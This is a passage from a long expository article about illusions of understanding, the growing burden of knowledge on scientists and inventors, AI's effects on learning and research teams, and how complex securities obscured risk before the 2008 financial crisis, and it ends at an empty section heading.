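Across 12 studies, participants' ratings of their own understanding typically fell by about a point between the start and the test question. The ratings rose again after participants read an expert's explanation, so they had not simply lost confidence in everything.

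Rozenblit and Keil also tested people on capital cities, film plots and procedures such as baking a cake. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) reports that the drop in people's ratings of their own knowledge was much smaller for facts and stories and absent for procedures, so they had not been overconfident about everything to begin with.

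People can easily check whether they know the capital of Brazil, and a cook can go through a recipe step by step, but an explanation has no obvious end. Someone who knows that a key lifts the pins in a lock may think that explains the lock, until somebody asks why the wrong key doesn't work. People also seldom have to explain devices to anyone, so they rarely discover what they are missing.

Rozenblit and Keil thought that visible parts made the illusion worse. A person looking at a can opener can figure out much of how it works on the spot, and may mistake this for something they already knew.

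### Drawing a bicycle

Ratings measure only what people think they know. Rebecca Lawson, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool, tested people's actual knowledge by asking them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame to a sketch of a bicycle. She also asked them to pick the correct version of each from four pictures, in case they were just bad at drawing. Lawson counted only mistakes that would have seriously impaired the bicycle. The most common was a chain around both wheels, which would have to stretch whenever the rider steered.

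| Group | People | Made an error in drawing | Chose a wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Non-experts who could look at a real bicycle | 58 | 16% | 12% |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9% | 13% |

The hint to think about how a bicycle works did not help. The second group did worse than the first, largely because it included more women, who made about three times as many errors as men. Lawson could not establish why women made more errors.

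Nearly all the non-experts had learned to ride. Like Polanyi's cyclist, who could stay upright without knowing the physics, many of Lawson's participants could ride without knowing where the chain went. Yet the first two groups had rated their knowledge at 4.6 and 4.2 out of 7, only about a point below the experts' 5.4. People who rated themselves higher did make fewer errors, but the ratings accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in errors.

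The non-experts who could look at a bicycle did about as well as the experts. Lawson suggested that people don't store such details because they can usually look at the object. She also suggested that they overestimate their understanding because they don't realise how much they depend on looking.

### Counting what other people know

People also seem to give themselves credit for what others know. *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), by Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb, describes four experiments with invented natural phenomena, such as a rock that glows without a source of light. Participants received no explanation of the phenomenon, but they rated their own understanding of it higher if told that scientists understood it than if told that scientists did not. This did not happen when participants were told that the scientists were keeping their explanation secret.

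The secrecy result suggests that people responded to whether they could get the explanation, not merely to whether it existed. Sloman and Rabb also tested whether participants had just inferred that an explained phenomenon must be easier to understand, and found that this inference could not account for the result.

Their community-of-knowledge hypothesis holds that people fail to distinguish their own knowledge from other people's. Sloman and Philip Fernbach argued in *The Knowledge Illusion* (2017) that this confusion is mostly a by-product of a useful habit, drawing on other people's knowledge to get things done. Someone who can easily reach a plumber has little need to keep track of which facts about toilets only the plumber knows.

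Keil (2010) similarly argued in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that hardly anyone could get by in the world if it required a detailed theory of how things work. He wrote that scientists may not be so different from everyone else, but that science succeeds because they learn to use what others understand. The Stanford physicists whose paper had 99 authors worked this way.

This is a good defence of relying on others, but a weaker defence of not noticing the gaps in one's own understanding. Someone who overrates how well they understand a toilet loses little, because plumbers exist and one will probably come. But someone who doesn't notice the gap has less reason to check that there is a plumber who will come.

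### What the ratings measure

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that part of the illusion came from how people interpret the rating scale. When people rate how well they understand a zip, they may think of what it does and how to use it, and realize that the researchers meant how its parts work only when they have to write an explanation. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone connecting a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves.

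Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this by asking 83 students about a zip and a hand-operated air pump. Some students got Rozenblit and Keil's original instructions, while others rated how deeply they understood the physical workings. With the clearer instructions, the drop in ratings disappeared for the pump and shrank for the zip. The students' explanations were still shallow, even when the researchers first had them compare each device with similar ones to bring more of its workings to mind. A high first rating may therefore accurately reflect that someone can use a zip and predict what it will do, even if they can't explain how it works.

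In three experiments, Ethan Meyers and his colleagues (2023) found that after people tried to explain one thing, such as how a zip works, they rated their understanding of unrelated things, such as how snow forms, lower than before. The usual explanation is that trying to explain a device exposes gaps in what a person knows about it. This doesn't account for the lower ratings on unrelated topics, because writing about zips cannot expose a gap in anyone's knowledge of snow. Perhaps people learn that explaining is hard in general, or become more cautious with the rating scale.

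The size of the drop in ratings is therefore a poor measure of how much someone had overrated their understanding of a particular device. Lawson's findings don't have this weakness, because a bicycle chain around the front wheel is a mistake however people interpret the rating scale.

Claims about politics have fared worse. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), by Fernbach, Sloman and two colleagues, reported that people who explained in detail how a policy would work became more moderate, while people who listed reasons for their opinion did not. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (2021) describes attempts to repeat this with groups of 306, 405 and 343 people. As before, explaining made people feel they understood less, but it did not moderate their views. FORRT's replication entry for the 2013 paper lists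 the 2021 paper and one from 2023 as failures to replicate. Sloman and Marc-Lluís Vives argued in 2022 that the effect is real but holds only for some issues. That may be right, but it is a much narrower claim than the original.

### Search engines and chatbots

If people count information they can easily find as their own knowledge, search engines should make them feel more knowledgeable. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil tested this in nine experiments published in 2015. People who had looked up explanations online then rated their ability to explain unrelated topics without help more highly. Even an unsuccessful search could have this effect, so the extra confidence did not come only from what people had read. According to *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people also judge how well they will remember information partly by how fast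 a search finds it.

People who ask a chatbot don't even have to choose between links. *Overconfidence without Understanding* describes an experiment in which 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, then wrote their explanations and rated them. One group first put the questions to a version of ChatGPT that gave prepared answers, another was given the same texts directly, and a third got nothing. The ChatGPT group's ratings fell furthest below their predictions. This group also wrote less accurate explanations than the students who were given the texts directly. Both groups received the same words, so something about getting them from a chatbot must have made the difference. However, each group had only about 34 students, so the result needs repeating.

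Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, compared four kinds of chatbot. Each of the 85 participants used one to learn about an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins. After each task they rated their understanding and answered an open question, which a researcher marked. People with a standard chatbot felt they understood well but learned the least. Another version asked people to restate each explanation in their own words, much as Rozenblit and Keil had done. This took more effort but brought people's ratings closest to their marks. People learned the most from a version that gave hints instead of answers.

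The style of AI answers may be part of the reason. In *The paradox of information abundance* (2025), people found ChatGPT's detailed answers to how-to questions more informative and trustworthy than Google's short ones, but did better on a surprise test after reading Google's. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review, cites an experiment with 301 people in which longer AI explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People can easily mistake the pleasure of reading a long, fluent explanation for understanding it.

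People who use AI can also perform better but judge their own performance less accurately. In *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, Dolan (2025) reports a study in which ChatGPT users scored higher on logic problems than people working alone, but overestimated their scores by a significant margin. Similarly, developers who accept AI-written code can easily mistake a program that runs for one they understand.

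Some evidence suggests that people partly notice when their understanding is shallow. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) covers seven experiments with 10,462 people, who developed shallower knowledge from a chatbot's summary than from an ordinary web search, even when the core facts were the same. Melumad (2025), who co-authored the research, writes in an article about it, *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, that using a chatbot "feels like effortless learning". But many participants reported that their knowledge was shallower.

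*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* likewise found that AI advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* also cites a study of 249 people in which those who overrated their own ability ignored AI advice they should have accepted. Chatbots can clearly inflate people's sense of understanding, but how much seems to depend on the task and on what the user has to do when working with the chatbot.

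In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people feel they understood an AI's decisions better, and those who felt this also tended to trust the AI more. They may really have understood more, but the experiments with ordinary chatbots give good reason to test people's understanding as well as ask them to rate it.

### When nobody has the explanation

Experts can overrate their understanding too. Fisher and Keil reported in 2016 that graduates overrated their ability to explain topics from their own degree subject, apparently because they did not realise how much they had forgotten. The philosopher Petri Ylikoski argued in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) that scientists may overrate the depth of their explanations. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) adds that people may mistake an authority's shallow explanation for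 a deep one, and predicts that such illusions will grow as information becomes easier to get.

Sloman and Rabb told their participants whether anyone understood the glowing rock, but users of a large technical system usually have to guess. They can see that the system works and that the organisation running it employs specialists, and both can remain true long after the explanation has been lost. At the insurer with the unexplained rule for plan K7, the claims staff might suppose that the programmers know the reason, while the programmers suppose that the lawyers do. Each group would be relying on others, as people sensibly do all the time, without feeling that anything was missing.

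The experiments tested individuals, mostly with simple devices, so applying the results to a whole organisation is an inference. But Rozenblit and Keil's method would work there too. If the insurer asked someone to write down, step by step, why each customer gets the payment they do, that person would eventually reach K7 and have to ask around.

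## Specialisation among scientists and inventors (2005–2026)

People can use a zip even if they overestimate how well they understand it, but to improve an existing technology they usually have to learn how it works first. In most fields, there is more to learn every year.

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2005), the economist Benjamin Jones uses the term "burden of knowledge" for the growing amount a newcomer must learn before reaching the frontier of a field. He illustrates it with the invention of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and worked out the design with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip. According to a history Jones quotes, probably only one person in the world knew how, an engineer named Federico Faggin.

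Inventors can respond to the burden of knowledge by studying for longer, which leaves less time to invent, or by learning a narrower field, which makes them depend on colleagues. In Jones's account, inventors specialise because nobody has time to learn everything, whereas Adam Smith's pin-makers divided their work because it was faster.

### The circle of knowledge

Jones pictured knowledge as a circle on which one stretch might be electronics and another biochemistry. Its depth, *D*, is the amount there is to learn. Each inventor chooses a breadth, *b*, which is the share of the circle they master. They therefore learn an amount *bD*, and their education costs

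*E* = (*bD*)^ε,

where ε describes how quickly the cost rises. If ε is 1, learning twice as much costs twice as much. If ε is 2, it costs four times as much.

Every idea also needs a breadth of knowledge, *k*. An inventor whose own breadth, *b*, is at least *k* can carry out the idea alone. Otherwise it takes a team of *k*/*b* people, rounded up. In the made-up figures below, ε is 1 and ideas are equally likely to need any breadth from 0 to 1.

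| | Depth *D* | Amount learned *bD* | Breadth *b* | Team for an idea with *k* = 0.6 | Average team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 20 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Depth doubles | 80 | 20 | 0.25 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Depth doubles and people learn 50% more | 80 | 30 | 0.375 | 2 | 1.9 |
| A new theory simplifies the field | 25 | 20 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |

In Jones's model, people study more as the economy grows, because a larger market makes inventions more valuable. Expertise narrows only if the depth of knowledge grows faster than the amount people choose to learn. Jones notes that depth can also fall in the scientific revolutions described by the historian Thomas Kuhn, when a new theory replaces an old one and may leave students with less to learn.

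The model also predicts, less obviously, that people in deep fields will study no longer than people in shallow ones. In the model, inventors avoid crowded fields and move towards better-paid ones until incomes even out. Since the amount worth spending on education is a fixed share of lifetime income, education evens out too. But people in deep fields master a narrower area and work in larger teams.

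### What the patents showed

Jones tested his predictions on US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The records did not include inventors' ages, so he looked up their names and postcodes on a website of birthdays and found ages for about 55,000 people.

The average age at first invention rose by about 0.6 years per decade. The average patent had 1.70 inventors in 1975 and 2.25 at the end of the period, and American teams grew by 17% per decade. To measure specialisation, Jones checked how often solo inventors switched fields between one patent and the next. They switched less often over time, which he interpreted as a 6% rise in specialisation per decade.

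Teams grew in all 36 technical fields he compared, but their size varied widely. Drug patents averaged 2.90 inventors, while patents for amusement devices averaged 1.41. Teams were also larger when a patent built on a larger number of earlier ones. Yet in 30 of the 36 fields, the average age at first invention was about 29, as the model predicts.

The evidence on age is the weakest part. Postcodes were available only for inventors who had not yet transferred their patent to a company or other organisation, so the sample covered 7.5% of American inventors and was not typical of the rest. Jones also counted only people whose first patent came between the ages of 25 and 35, which limits how much the average age could differ between fields. He got similar results with other age ranges, but any range has the same drawback.

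*Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2008) found that the average age at which Nobel Prize winners and famous inventors made their great achievements rose by about six years over the 20th century, or about eight years after adjusting for field and country of birth. Jones attributed about 40% of the rise to the ageing of the population, which made any given discovery more likely to come from an older person.

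The rest came from a later start. He estimated that these people typically began productive research at about 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000, and they did not make up for the delay by achieving more in later life. When the world wars interrupted scientists' training, they had to complete it before making their discoveries, which suggests the training was necessary.

### Teams, Soviet mathematics and slower progress

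In 2007 Stefan Wuchty, Jones and Brian Uzzi published a study of 19.9 million research papers. The average science and engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. The share of mathematics papers with more than one author also rose, from 19% to 57%, so expensive equipment cannot be the whole explanation.

Individual scientists also seem to be working in a narrower range of fields. Risha, Lin and colleagues, in *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, counted scientists as generalists if no single field accounted for half of their papers. The share of generalists fell from about 49% in the 1960s to 36% in the 2010s.

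These trends fit Jones's model, but many other things changed over the same decades. The collapse of the Soviet Union provided a better test. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely apart from the West and were especially strong in some subfields. When their results became widely available after 1990, Western mathematicians in those subfields had much more to learn. *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016) found that teams grew more in the subfields where the Soviets had been strongest. An earlier version, *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (2013), reports that researchers in these subfields also cited more Soviet work, so they were evidently using the newly available results.

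However, many Soviet mathematicians arrived along with their ideas. Borjas and Doran reported in 2012 that American mathematicians whose research overlapped with that of the Soviets became less productive. Some moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. Tougher competition may therefore have encouraged mathematicians to work together, whether or not they had more to learn.

If researchers are becoming more specialised, each may also achieve less. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom of Stanford University and three colleagues compared the rate of progress in several industries with the number of people working on it. Chipmakers had kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but doing so took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found that progress per researcher had fallen in farming and medicine too. A growing burden of knowledge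 could explain this, but so could a shortage of easy discoveries, and Jones acknowledges that it is hard to tell the two apart from productivity alone.

### Other explanations

The way universities fund and reward research could produce some of the same trends. Grant committees that favour people with long records make it harder to start young, and researchers whose careers depend on how many papers they publish can help one another by sharing authorship. Both probably matter in universities, but they are less convincing as explanations for the trends in patents. Jones found that teams had also grown in companies and government, and listing someone who did not contribute to an invention can make an American patent invalid.

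Teamwork may also have become easier to organise. Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2024) studied 1.6 million American patents in *Inventing Modern Invention* and found that teamwork increased rapidly from the early 1920s. Inventors had often worked with relatives, but firms and their research laboratories accounted for almost all of the increase between 1920 and 1945. A chemist and an engineer can each specialise more easily when they work in the same laboratory. Hartog and colleagues also found that inventors were taking longer to learn their trade, so their results are compatible with Jones's model.

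A more basic objection is that new ideas often make old ones unnecessary. Medieval astronomers predicted planetary movements with elaborate combinations of circles, which nobody needed once Johannes Kepler showed in the early 17th century that planets move in ellipses. People can also use the results of knowledge they don't have. A biologist can work with an electron microscope without being able to build one, just as a programmer can use a module without reading its code.

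Jones's model allows for this because depth can fall, so the disagreement is about how often it falls. Physics students still learn Newton's mechanics before Einstein's, and Kepler had to master the old astronomy before he could replace it.

### Is science becoming less disruptive?

If new work often made old work unnecessary, later researchers would cite the new and ignore the old. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, used this idea to study 25 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They gave each one a score called the CD index:

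CD = (*F* − *B*)/(*F* + *B* + *R*).

Here *F* is the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both, and *R* is the number that cite only its references. If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both and two cite only the older works, the score is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. A score of 1 means that the paper completely displaced its predecessors, and −1 means that every later paper that cited it also cited its predecessors. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scored 0.62.

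Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruptiveness score of papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The number of highly disruptive papers hardly changed, but they became a much smaller share of the total.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, blamed the decline on missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, *B* and *R* are both zero, so a single later citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1. Because of a bug in plotting software, a chart in the original study omitted about 970,000 papers with this score, although they still counted towards the averages. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers and 100 patents with a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references.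 Such entries were more common among older works. Without the perfect scores, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics had sampled papers from a different and worse database. A fifth of the works they could match in that database were not research. The database included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books. Of the critics' 100 papers, 48 were also in the database behind the original study, which had correctly recorded the references of 45. When Park and colleagues used the critics' method to adjust for papers with no references, the average score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They point out that this drop is about as large as the difference between an average paper and one that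 won a Nobel Prize.

*Nature* published the critique and the reply together on 12 August 2026. By then the critics had chosen a milder title, which VUB, their university in Brussels, gives as *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*. Both sides may be largely right. A decline remains, but at 0.082 it is less than a quarter of the original fall in the physical sciences, so most of the original fall seems to have come from missing references and changes in how people cite.

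The apparent decline in disruptiveness may not be real. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that the index falls simply because papers cite more works than they used to. According to The Economist, their analysis suggested that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), however, lists 105 studies, most of which found a decline. The list is not fully independent, because Park, Leahey and Funk helped compile it and many of the studies use similar indexes. A few studies use measures other than citations, such as how much new car models differ from earlier ones. Disruptiveness rose in some young fields, such as fetal surgery.

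A real decline would mean that new work was replacing less of what people already had to learn. Jones's model predicts this if the burden of knowledge is growing, but the decline would not show that the burden had caused it.

### A proof that few people can follow

The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in mathematics, is an extreme case of how much there can be to learn. A group is a set of operations that people can combine and undo, such as the rotations that leave a cube looking the same. A simple group is one that does not break down into smaller groups, much as a prime number does not break down into smaller factors. The theorem lists every simple group that has a finite number of operations. Most belong to a few infinite families, but 26 do not, and the largest of these, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ operations.

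About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, mostly between the 1950s and the early 1980s. It fills at least 10,000 pages in some 500 articles, and few people, if any, have read it all. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in the early 1980s that it was complete. But one part depended on an unpublished manuscript of about 800 pages that turned out to be unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with a proof of about 1,200 pages.

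Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon had meanwhile begun to write a shorter, more orderly version of the whole proof. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume appeared. The tenth came out in 2023, when Lyons and Solomon were in their seventies, and they planned more. Few younger mathematicians had learned the methods, since the main problem seemed to be solved and careers depend on new results. Once the mathematicians who wrote the proof had died, a reader who found a mistake in the articles might have nobody to ask whether it mattered.

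In Jones's terms, the new version is an attempt to reduce the depth of the subject so that one person can learn it again. Computers can also help by checking proofs. In 2012 a team led by Georges Gonthier finished a six-year computer check of one early part of the proof, a 255-page article from 1963. The check confirmed that the theorem was correct, but a mathematician who wanted to know why it was true still had to study the argument.

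### AI and research teams

AI could reduce the need for colleagues by helping people work in fields they have not studied. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports that co-authors' contributions overlapped less as AI use spread, and suggests that scientists may be combining several fields with less help from specialists.

Evidence on team size is mixed. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) cites one study in which teams shrank among non-native English speakers after ChatGPT appeared, and another in which single-author papers became more common again in several fields. A third found that AI-related resources were moving towards larger teams. The first result may have little to do with the burden of knowledge, since some non-native speakers may have stopped needing a colleague to correct their English.

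Fourie (2026) argues in *AI and the Research Team* that AI could first enlarge teams and then shrink them. AI makes research cheaper, so a laboratory takes on more of it and needs more people for the tasks AI cannot do. As AI takes over those tasks too, the laboratory needs fewer people. In Fourie's benchmark, AI does a task for a tenth of what a person costs. A laboratory whose tasks AI could eventually do would then employ 2.2 times as many assistants once AI did half the work, 6.5 times as many at 93%, 2.5 times as many at 99%, and none at 100%.

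The laboratory would have to do almost 90 times as much research as before to reach that peak. It is hard to see who would pay for that, so teams might start to shrink much earlier. Fourie's data on 2,279 lead researchers showed no detectable effect of AI on team size up to the end of 2025, when researchers were only beginning to use AI coding agents regularly. He expects teams in algebra, number theory and theoretical computer science to start shrinking around 2027 or 2028 if researchers fully adopt AI. In mathematics, an AI system had already produced a computer-checked proof that settled a problem posed by Paul Erdős in January 2026, and by the end of June a public list recorded dozens of open problems that AI had fully solved.

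Fourie also warns that junior researchers may learn judgement by doing the work that AI would take over. The group theorists had trouble finding successors even without AI.

Teams could get smaller without the burden of knowledge becoming lighter. If AI made learning easier, each inventor could master a larger share of the circle. But AI can also supply the missing knowledge without teaching it to anyone. Without AI, an inventor with a breadth of 0.25 needs two teammates for an idea that requires 0.6, and the three together understand all of it. With AI, the inventor might manage alone, and nobody on the project would understand the other 0.35.

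## Structured finance and the crisis of 2008

Investors could not test the securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis before relying on them, as engineers usually can with an invention, even one that nobody fully understands. The securities depended on payments from huge numbers of American home buyers, and the people who designed and rated them had never seen how they would perform if house prices fell across the whole country.

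### From mortgages to CDOs

A bank that makes a mortgage can keep it and collect the payments for decades, or sell it. In securitisation, a bank sells thousands of mortgages to a separate company, which pays for them by selling securities to investors. The investors receive the borrowers' payments, while the bank gets its money back at once and can lend it again.

The company usually sells investors claims of different rank on the pool, called tranches. Investors in the junior tranche lose money first. Those in the senior tranche lose nothing until the tranches below it are worthless, so they accept a lower return. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) divides a pool of loans, bonds or other debts in this way. The pool can also consist of tranches from earlier securitisations, and a CDO built from the tranches of other CDOs is called a CDO-squared.

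Rating agencies grade debt by how likely borrowers are to default. Coval, Jurek and Stafford report in *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009) that about 60% of structured products had the top grade, AAA, compared with less than 1% of company bonds. Yet many of the loans behind the structured products were risky. Lending to "subprime" borrowers, whose credit was too poor for an ordinary mortgage, grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006.

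### Two bonds

Coval and colleagues use an example of two bonds to show how risky debts can produce a safe security. Each bond has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing; otherwise it pays $1. A company pools the bonds and sells two $1 claims on the pool. The junior claim pays only if neither bond defaults, while the senior claim pays unless both do.

If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and the junior claim fails 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time. But if the bonds always default together, the senior claim fails 10% of the time and is no safer than either bond. In general, it fails with probability 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between the defaults. A correlation of only 0.1 nearly doubles the risk, to 1.9%.

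The company can repeat the process with the junior claims from two separate pools. A new senior claim on these fails only if both junior claims fail. If all four bonds are independent, the new claim fails 0.19 × 0.19 = 3.6% of the time, so a security made entirely from the riskiest pieces looks much safer than the original bonds. The company could also combine two senior claims. The table shows how often each claim would fail if the company's assumptions were right, and if they were wrong in two different ways.

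| Claim | Bonds default 10% of the time, independently | Bonds default 20% of the time, independently | Bonds default 10% of the time, all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bond | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Junior claim on two bonds | 19% | 36% | 10% |
| Senior claim on two bonds | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| Senior claim on two junior claims | 3.6% | 13% | 10% |
| Senior claim on two senior claims | 0.01% | 0.16% | 10% |

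If the bonds are twice as likely to default as the company thought, a senior claim on two bonds is four times as likely to fail, and a senior claim on two of those senior claims is 16 times as likely. If the bonds instead always default together, that last claim fails 1,000 times as often as expected. Correlation moves losses from the junior claims, whose buyers expected them, to the supposedly safe senior claims, without changing the average loss on the bonds.

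Coval and colleagues also simulated a more realistic deal, using 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and losing half its value. In each pool, a junior tranche absorbed losses of up to 6%, a middle tranche absorbed the next 6%, and a senior tranche absorbed the rest. The middle tranches barely qualified as "investment grade". But when the researchers pooled all 40 middle tranches and divided them at the same points, everything above the bottom 6% qualified for a AAA rating.

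Raising the bonds' assumed risk of default from 5% to 10% cut the expected payoff by 8% for the original middle tranches, but by 50% for the AAA middle tranche built from them. The original senior tranches lost only 0.01%.

Real CDOs were vulnerable to both kinds of error. Large-scale subprime lending was new, so there was little history for estimating defaults. Many pools contained loans from the same areas and the same years, which made borrowers more likely to default together. By value, the share of CDOs that held other structured securities rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

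In March 2007 an investment firm asked the rating agency Fitch what its model of subprime securities depended on. Fitch answered that the model used borrowers' credit scores and assumed that house prices would keep rising by a few per cent a year. If prices fell by 1% or 2% a year for a long time, the model would break down completely.

Even an accurate rating measures only how likely a security is to fail, not whether it will fail at the same time as everything else. A large pool averages out the bad luck of individual borrowers, as Weaver's insurance company does with individual deaths, so the senior tranche fails mainly in severe recessions. Coval and colleagues argue that investors should have demanded much higher returns for that risk.

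### Losing track of the risk

An investor who distrusted the ratings could in principle have read the documents, but Haldane (2009), then a senior official at the Bank of England, estimated in the speech *Rethinking the financial network* that an investor in a CDO-squared would have had to read more than a billion pages.

Haldane's table puts the reading for an investor in a CDO-squared at 1,125,000,300 pages. This is too high because it multiplies the pages of the CDO prospectuses by the pages of the mortgage prospectuses instead of adding them. Haldane assumed that the CDO-squared had a 300-page prospectus and held tranches of 125 CDOs. Each CDO also had a 300-page prospectus and held 150 mortgage securities, with 200 pages each. The correct total is 300 + 125 × (300 + 150 × 200) = 3,787,800 pages. At a page a minute and 2,000 hours a year, reading them would take about 32 years, and reading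 the pages for a single CDO would take about three months. Many CDOs held the same securities, so a real investor would have had less to read.

Haldane compared structured credit to a watch made from parts of 1,000 other watches. Simon's watchmaker Hora built assemblies that held together on their own, whereas a CDO-squared depended on pieces of many other deals.

In *The Panic of 2007*, the economist Gary Gorton (2008) argued that mortgage losses turned into a panic because this structure caused a loss of information about where the risks were and how large they were. A lender could know the borrower, and the buyer of a mortgage security could at least study the loans in its pool. But the buyer of a CDO tranche was at least one step further away, and Gorton argued that looking through all the levels to the underlying mortgages was not practical.

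Credit derivatives made the risks even harder to follow. In a credit default swap, one party pays another for insurance against a default, and neither has to own the debt. Banks could therefore pass subprime risk to investors without any securities changing hands. Marginal Revolution's *Why exactly are those mortgage-backed securities so hard to trade* (2008) quotes Gorton as writing that the location and extent of the risk from recent subprime loans was "unknown to anyone". The carmakers that all depended on one pigment factory had a similar problem, but they could identify the factory once it closed.

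In 2006 dealers introduced the ABX indices, which tracked the prices of subprime securities. *The Subprime Panic* (Gorton, 2008) describes how trading in these indices brought together information that had been scattered across the market. One index of lower-rated securities fell from 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008. Investors could now see that the losses were large, but not who was bearing them.

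Investment banks relied on short-term loans, for which they put up securities as collateral. The Big Questions' *What Really Went Wrong* (2010), a summary of Gorton's work, describes how worried lenders asked for more collateral. When several asked a bank at once, it did not have enough, so the lenders withdrew their money, as depositors do in a bank run. Each lender was acting sensibly, but the loans were so short that there was little time to sort sound banks from unsound ones. This made the system tightly coupled in Perrow's sense.

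The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Haldane notes that people believed the bank was a party to about $5 trillion of credit default swaps. Net payouts on swaps that insured against Lehman's own failure came to only about $5 billion, but nobody could have been sure of that beforehand.

### A trap that buyers cannot find

The investors Gorton described lacked information. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (2012), Arora, Barak and colleagues asked whether a seller could cheat buyers who had all the documents and a correct model of the risks.

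Some things are much easier to put together than to take apart. Multiplying 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977 is quicker than finding those two numbers from the answer. If the answer has 1,000 digits, no known method on an ordinary computer could find the two numbers in a reasonable time. Arora and colleagues show that a seller can gain a similar advantage over buyers by choosing which loans go into which CDO.

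In the model, the seller has many groups of similar loans. Loans in the good groups default half the time, and loans in the other groups, called "lemons", always default. The seller knows which groups are lemons, but buyers know only roughly how many to expect. The seller divides all the loans among many CDOs. In the simplest version, a CDO pays a fixed amount unless too many of its loans default, in which case it pays nothing and the seller keeps whatever the loans bring in.

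Suppose each CDO has 100 loans and fails if more than 65 of them default. Without lemons, about 50 loans default, give or take five, and the CDO fails about once in 1,000 times. A few lemons in every CDO make little difference. But a CDO with 40 lemons fails about 88% of the time. The seller can therefore profit by concentrating the lemons in some of the CDOs, which Arora and colleagues call a "booby trap".

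The buyer's problem can be drawn as a row of dots for the CDOs above a row of dots for the groups of loans, with a line from each CDO to every group from which it has a loan. If the seller mixed the loans at random, the lines spread out fairly evenly. If the seller has set a trap, some CDOs have unusually many lines to the same few groups. The buyer can see every line but does not know which dots to check. If 20 out of 100 groups are lemons, there are more than 500 billion billion possible sets of 20.

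Computer scientists call such a cluster a dense subgraph. Some clusters are easy to find even when there are a large number of possibilities. For example, a buyer can expose a crude trap by counting how many groups each pair of CDOs has in common. But no one knows a fast way to find a more carefully sized trap. The argument assumes that none exists, which most specialists believe but nobody has proved.

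The model also assumes, for simplicity, that groups of loans default independently of one another and that the seller has to sell many CDOs rather than put everything into one. A trap does less damage to ordinary tranches, which lose value gradually, than to all-or-nothing CDOs. It does the most damage to an all-or-nothing CDO-squared, where it can destroy nearly the whole payout of a security that would be almost perfectly safe if the seller had mixed the loans honestly.

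None of this shows that any bank set such a trap before 2008. Arora and colleagues write that the usual explanation, faulty models, is "probably correct". They add that their own explanation would be hard to test, because there is no public record of the trades and a trap might be impossible to prove even after the losses. The buyers in their paper also know they might be cheated and therefore offer less, whereas real buyers in 2006 paid too much. The paper is more useful as a warning that publishing every document and correcting every model might still not protect buyers.

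### Did complexity cause the crisis?

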